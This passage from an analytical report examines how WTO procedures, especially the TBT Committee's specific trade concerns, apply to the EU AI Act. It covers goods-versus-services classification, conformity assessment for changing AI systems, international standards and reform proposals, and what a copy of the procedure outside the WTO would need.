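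The argument about consent is sound, particularly since researchers treat two years of silence as a sign of resolution, but it doesn't show that the respondent feels any pressure. The Goods Council now uses a similar threshold, asking members about the status of concerns they have not raised for two years, though it lets them reopen a concern even after reporting it resolved. The best evidence that the respondent might feel pressure is a concern about Indian telecommunications rules, which members raised 30 times between 2010 and 2020 while India kept postponing the date the rules would apply. Lachmann thinks the concern may have been instrumental in those delays. The 26 rounds on China's Cybersecurity Law are evidence against such pressure. Because repeating a concern takes so little effort, the fact that governments keep doing it is only weak evidence that they expect results.

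The case that repeating a concern has an effect is strongest after a law is adopted, when the details of enforcement are still open. Members continued to raise REACH for ten years after it entered into force in 2007, and during that time the EU adopted measures to help smaller companies comply and gave technical assistance to developing countries. China's concern about the AI Act left the agenda before companies had to comply with any part of the law.

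## Whether the procedure fits AI rules, and what a copy would need

WTO members discussed China's complaint about the AI Act in committee without settling whether the TBT Agreement covers the Act. The agreement applies to goods, and much AI is provided as a service. This question has hardly affected the committee's discussions, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute before a panel.

### Goods, services and software

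A hospital scanner with built-in AI is the easy case because it crosses the border as a physical product. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers it uncontroversial to apply goods rules to such products. The AI Act adds requirements to the checks that medical devices already go through. Ko (2026), in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act*, sees a strong case that the TBT Agreement covers those combined checks. Ko is an official in South Korea's trade and industry ministry, writing in a personal capacity.

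When an employer in Madrid uses a browser to run a hiring program on servers in California, only data crosses the border. The TBT Agreement excludes services, and Sekine thinks the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is the natural treaty for this case.

Software is hard to classify when it can be supplied as either a good or a service, and there is no agreement on which trade rules then apply. Sekine's example is AI-based car navigation, which a driver can buy as a dedicated device or download as a phone app. Sekine notes that the EU considers services rules applicable even if a physical good could deliver the same service. Yet the EU notified the whole AI Act, including the rules for stand-alone software, under a goods treaty. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls a general "goods" label for generative AI "legally and strategically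 untenable".

One law can fall under both treaties, as the Appellate Body held in a 1997 dispute over Canadian rules on magazines. Ko sees a practical problem if the TBT duties apply only to the physical part of a product. A government could notify its rules for the scanner but leave out those for the cloud software the scanner depends on, and other members could not then judge the full effect on their trade.

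A member that thinks an AI rule belongs under GATS can take it to the Council for Trade in Services, where Lachmann counts six digital concerns up to mid-2025. Other governments get less warning there, because GATS requires members to report new laws but not drafts. According to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), 72 governments accounting for 92.5% of world services trade go beyond that requirement. Under rules in force since February 2024, they publish draft requirements on licensing, qualifications and technical standards and consider comments from anyone affected, but the rules don't require them to notify the WTO of the drafts.

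### The three-part test

If a government challenged the Act under the TBT Agreement, the panel would have to decide whether the Act is a technical regulation. The Appellate Body held in disputes over asbestos and sardines that a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, lay down product characteristics, and be mandatory.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty passes the test if a high-risk system counts as a product. The Act defines which systems are high-risk, so the product is identifiable even though it names no particular program. Logging is a feature of the system itself, which an inspector can check by running it, and compliance is mandatory.

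Article 10 is more difficult. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. This rule governs how a developer builds the system, and the treaty covers production methods only if they relate to the product's characteristics. In a 2014 dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body required a "sufficient nexus" between the production method and those characteristics. Azevedo recounts that it did not say which methods meet that test, because the question raised "important systemic issues".

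Training data probably has that link, because it affects how the finished product behaves. A hiring model trained on the records of a company that rarely employed women, for example, is likely to rank women lower. (Who hunted a seal, by contrast, makes no difference to the fur.) The link is weaker for the Act's requirement that providers run a quality management system, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, because two companies could sell identical software even if only one had such a strategy.

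The Appellate Body has tended to classify a measure as a whole, by its main features. The outcome could therefore depend on whether a panel saw the Act as mainly about the characteristics of AI systems or about how companies make and manage them. Ko classifies the Act as a technical regulation without working through the seal problem. A more recent panel, in Malaysia's case against the EU over palm oil, accepted that a product's quality can be one of its characteristics, which supports Ko's reading. The EU's decision to notify the Act does not settle how it should be classified, and Azevedo thinks the classification needs reassessing against the case law.

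In *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, Soprana (2024) found that the Act's outright bans could conflict with both treaties. Sekine concentrates on services. A ban could amount to a limit on the number of suppliers in a sector the EU has promised to open. The duty to allow human oversight could count as a technical standard, which WTO negotiators have defined to include how a company supplies a service.

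The EU would then have to show that its restriction is necessary under one of the GATS exceptions, which cover public morals, safety and privacy, among other things. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the rule contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, and ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Sekine concludes that the Act could pass this test, but considers such black-or-white tests a poor way to assess AI rules and would rather see governments develop those rules in free trade and digital economy agreements.

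### Certifying a system that changes

Ko's main subject is conformity assessment. Under Article 5.1.2 of the TBT Agreement, a procedure may be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that a product complies. This rule works for a kettle, which a laboratory can test once, but less well for an AI system, which may keep learning after it goes on sale.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and that were part of the original assessment. Ko argues that if the EU applies the requirement loosely, the original assessment will be a poor guide to the system people are using two years later, but if minor updates trigger a new assessment, the procedure may be stricter than the treaty allows. Both problems depend on how the EU applies the Act, and Ko identifies possible conflicts,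 not breaches. WTO rulings also allow stricter procedures under the treaty where non-compliance would be more dangerous.

Ko points to another possible conflict over trade secrets. The Act can give certification bodies access to a trained model and its parameters (the numbers that determine its output), but the treaty protects confidential business information. Even with that access, an assessor may not be able to tell why the model reached a decision.

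The study also reports that when China raised its concern in March and July 2022, it argued that developers of machine learning could not realistically supply data "free of errors and complete", as the draft required, and asked the EU to delete or clarify the wording. The adopted Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Like the amendment on source code, this change moved the text toward China's position. But Sekine notes that the original wording had already been criticized as too heavy a burden on developers, so the EU might have made the change without China's objection.

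Ko's most important point for trade concerns is about notification. If a regulator cannot specify in advance how it will judge a system that keeps changing, its notice will contain only general criteria, and other governments will have little to comment on.

### Why scope matters less in committee

The TBT Committee does not rule on whether a measure falls within the treaty. A government that notifies a measure the treaty may not cover commits to little beyond receiving and discussing comments. Azevedo points out that no member will be criticized for being too transparent. According to Ko, the Committee has also encouraged members to notify when they are unsure how a measure will affect trade.

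In earlier digital concerns, responding members did sometimes argue that the TBT Agreement did not cover their measures. India argued that its measures fell outside the agreement because their objective was national security. The United States replied that the agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective. A listed objective can help justify a technical regulation, but the regulation is still subject to the agreement. In another case, South Korea said that its standard for a wireless internet platform belonged under GATS. The EU could have made a similar argument about cloud-based AI.

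Lachmann finds that such objections were always few and that recent respondents have stopped making them. The change suits members, since one that denied the Committee's competence over its own AI law would find it awkward to question another member's. The legal question remains open, however, because the EU could still argue before a panel that the treaty does not cover its AI law. If it won that argument, the TBT claims would fail.

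### Unlisted aims and unfinished standards

The AI Act is partly meant to protect fundamental rights, which Article 2.2 does not name as a legitimate objective. The list is open, and the Appellate Body accepted an unlisted aim in the dispute over American country-of-origin labels on meat. The EU could therefore defend a rule against discriminatory hiring software on its merits.

It would lose a legal advantage, though, because the presumption in favour of rules that follow international standards covers only the objectives the treaty names. The panel on Australia's tobacco packaging confirmed this limit and placed the burden of proof on the government claiming the presumption. Sekine suggests that the EU could treat fundamental rights as a matter of public morals under GATS.

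The international standards are unfinished as well. By August 2024, the main joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission had published 31 AI standards and was working on another 36, according to Azevedo. Many AI standards are guidelines that leave much to national law, so it is hard to tell whether a law accords with them. Few countries in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia take part in the joint committee.

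Governments can also disagree about whose standards count, because the TBT Agreement, unlike the SPS Agreement, does not name the standard-setting bodies. China has more influence in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and has tried to shift standards work there. The EU wants the standards that support the AI Act to fit its values and fundamental rights. Ko thinks that if the EU found an ISO standard inadequate and imposed its own specifications, this could conflict with the treaty duty to use international guidance.

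Where international standards are missing, more draft rules fall under the duty to notify, because it covers drafts with no such standard. But a member raising a trade concern then cannot make the simplest argument, that the regulator ignored a standard it could have used. The remaining grounds, discrimination and excessive strictness, are harder to show for a law like the AI Act.

### Making more of the existing committees

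The WTO Secretariat defends the existing tools by arguing that the TBT Agreement leaves "ample policy space to regulate AI" while steering governments away from discriminatory and needlessly restrictive rules. It also argues that sound standards and certification build the trust on which trade in AI depends. Its report gives its own views, not those of WTO members, and it has an interest in the WTO's relevance. Its account of the law is fair, but there is little evidence on whether committee discussions improve AI rules.

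The Committee's thematic sessions may suit AI better than trade concerns do, because no member has to defend its law in them. Standards bodies and companies can also take part. According to eTrade for all, participants in the June 2023 session on intangible digital products wanted more use of international standards but recognised that privacy and ethics are hard to harmonise. Thematic sessions, including this one and the one in November 2025, produce no formal position, so their effect is even harder to trace than that of a trade concern.

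In its latest three-yearly review, the Committee agreed to hold joint thematic sessions with other WTO bodies. These could help with AI, which falls between goods and services, but Lachmann notes that the plan does not clearly cover it. The plan also does not address members repeating the same complaint in several bodies.

Other proposals would change how concerns are handled. Wolfe (2020) called for members to report when they have resolved a concern, and Cássehgari Possada and colleagues later made the same proposal. The Goods Council has since adopted the idea, but the TBT Committee has not. Azevedo wants deeper technical discussion, more openness about bilateral settlements, and possibly a facilitator like the one available for SPS disputes. In *Da transparência às normas técnicas*, Azevedo (2025) again finds the TBT tools valuable for AI governance but in need of reform. Lachmann has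 the same doubts about mediation as about bilateral talks. Reporting outcomes looks like the best first step, since it would take little effort and would show whether the more ambitious reforms are worth attempting.

The discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026) proposes something closer to a dedicated procedure for AI. Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, suggests that WTO members explore stronger notification and consultation for major AI measures with cross-border effects. Depending on the measure, this would happen in the bodies for technical barriers, services or e-commerce. AI services would then get the kind of early consultation that the TBT Committee provides for goods. The paper does not specify who would decide which measures are major, or how long other governments would have to comment.

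### Whose costs get heard

A trade committee is likely to hear more about exporters' costs than about the risks a rule addresses. Companies that lose sales can ask their governments to raise their complaints. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program has no equivalent route and may never learn that a program was involved.

In the June 2023 debate on Ireland's alcohol labels, for example, the United States, Mexico, the Dominican Republic and others supported the aim of informing drinkers about health risks, but complained about the cost of labels specific to one country and questioned the scientific basis of the warnings. The EU replied that companies could add the information by sticker after export and would have three years to adapt. Nobody disputed that Ireland could pursue a health objective, but much of the discussion was about the cost to foreign producers.

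The usual reply is that the treaty protects legitimate objectives and lets each member choose its own level of protection. Benifei similarly wants to manage friction between national rules without challenging the legitimacy of regulation. The reply is a good answer to the charge that trade law forbids strict AI rules, but it is less convincing about the Committee's agenda, which governments set, often on behalf of their exporters. Regulators there have to defend rules that may be too strict but not rules that may be too weak.

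The protection also depends on how a treaty is drafted. Bot Populi's *What Does Trade Have to Do with AI Regulation* criticises a digital trade agreement in which governments cannot use the exception for financial regulation to avoid their obligations under the agreement. Such an exception protects very little. The TBT Agreement is safer for regulators because it considers their aims as part of the basic test of whether a rule complies.

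The AI Act provides little evidence that the Committee weakens strict rules, since the EU raised the top fine after China called the penalties disproportionate. A smaller country that depends on exports to the complaining members might find their objections harder to ignore.

### What a copy would need

Benifei's and Azevedo's proposals would keep the procedure inside the WTO. An AI body outside the WTO could easily copy parts of the procedure, but other parts depend on the treaty behind it.

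| Feature | TBT Committee | AI body outside the WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of draft rules | A treaty duty, which members do not always meet | Governments would have to agree to a new duty |
| Comment period | At least 60 days recommended | Easy to copy once drafts are notified |
| Open agenda | Any member can list a concern | Easy to copy if no member can block an item |
| Public minutes | Yes | Easy to copy, though delegates may speak less freely |
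| Shared legal yardstick | Discrimination, necessity and use of international standards | Would need new rules specific enough to apply to a law |
| Possible dispute | Yes, though an appeal can leave it undecided | Only if governments agreed to a tribunal |

The hardest part to replace would be the benchmark for judging national laws. Forty-seven governments, counting the EU, had signed up to the OECD's AI Principles by mid-2024, but principles such as transparency and accountability are too broad to show whether a particular law goes too far. Azevedo makes the same criticism of most international AI instruments. Under the digital economy agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, the parties need only "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI.

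A copy of the procedure could start with narrower questions based on Articles 2.5 and 6.1 of the TBT Agreement, such as whether the regulator has explained which risk the rule addresses and whether another country's test would give the same assurance. A regulator can answer these questions without conceding that its law is unlawful.

Losing the possibility of a dispute might matter less than it seems, since no digital concern in Lachmann's study has led to one. But rulings also settle the meaning of words such as "necessary". Without a tribunal, the new body would have to settle those meanings through its own decisions, as the TBT Committee has partly done with its recommendations.

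A copy's membership would matter more. China is the only government known to have raised the AI Act in the TBT Committee, but it is not in the OECD and was not among the ten signatories of the Council of Europe's binding AI convention in September 2024. A procedure limited to either group would have excluded it. Nearly all digital concerns involve China, the EU or the United States, so a copy that lacked any of the three would miss many of the disagreements it was meant to handle.

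A new body could also correct the Committee's bias by letting governments complain that a rule is missing or too weak. One country might object that another lets developers release models without testing them for dangerous uses, even though people anywhere can use them. The TBT Committee has no real way to handle that complaint, because a specific trade concern must be about a measure.
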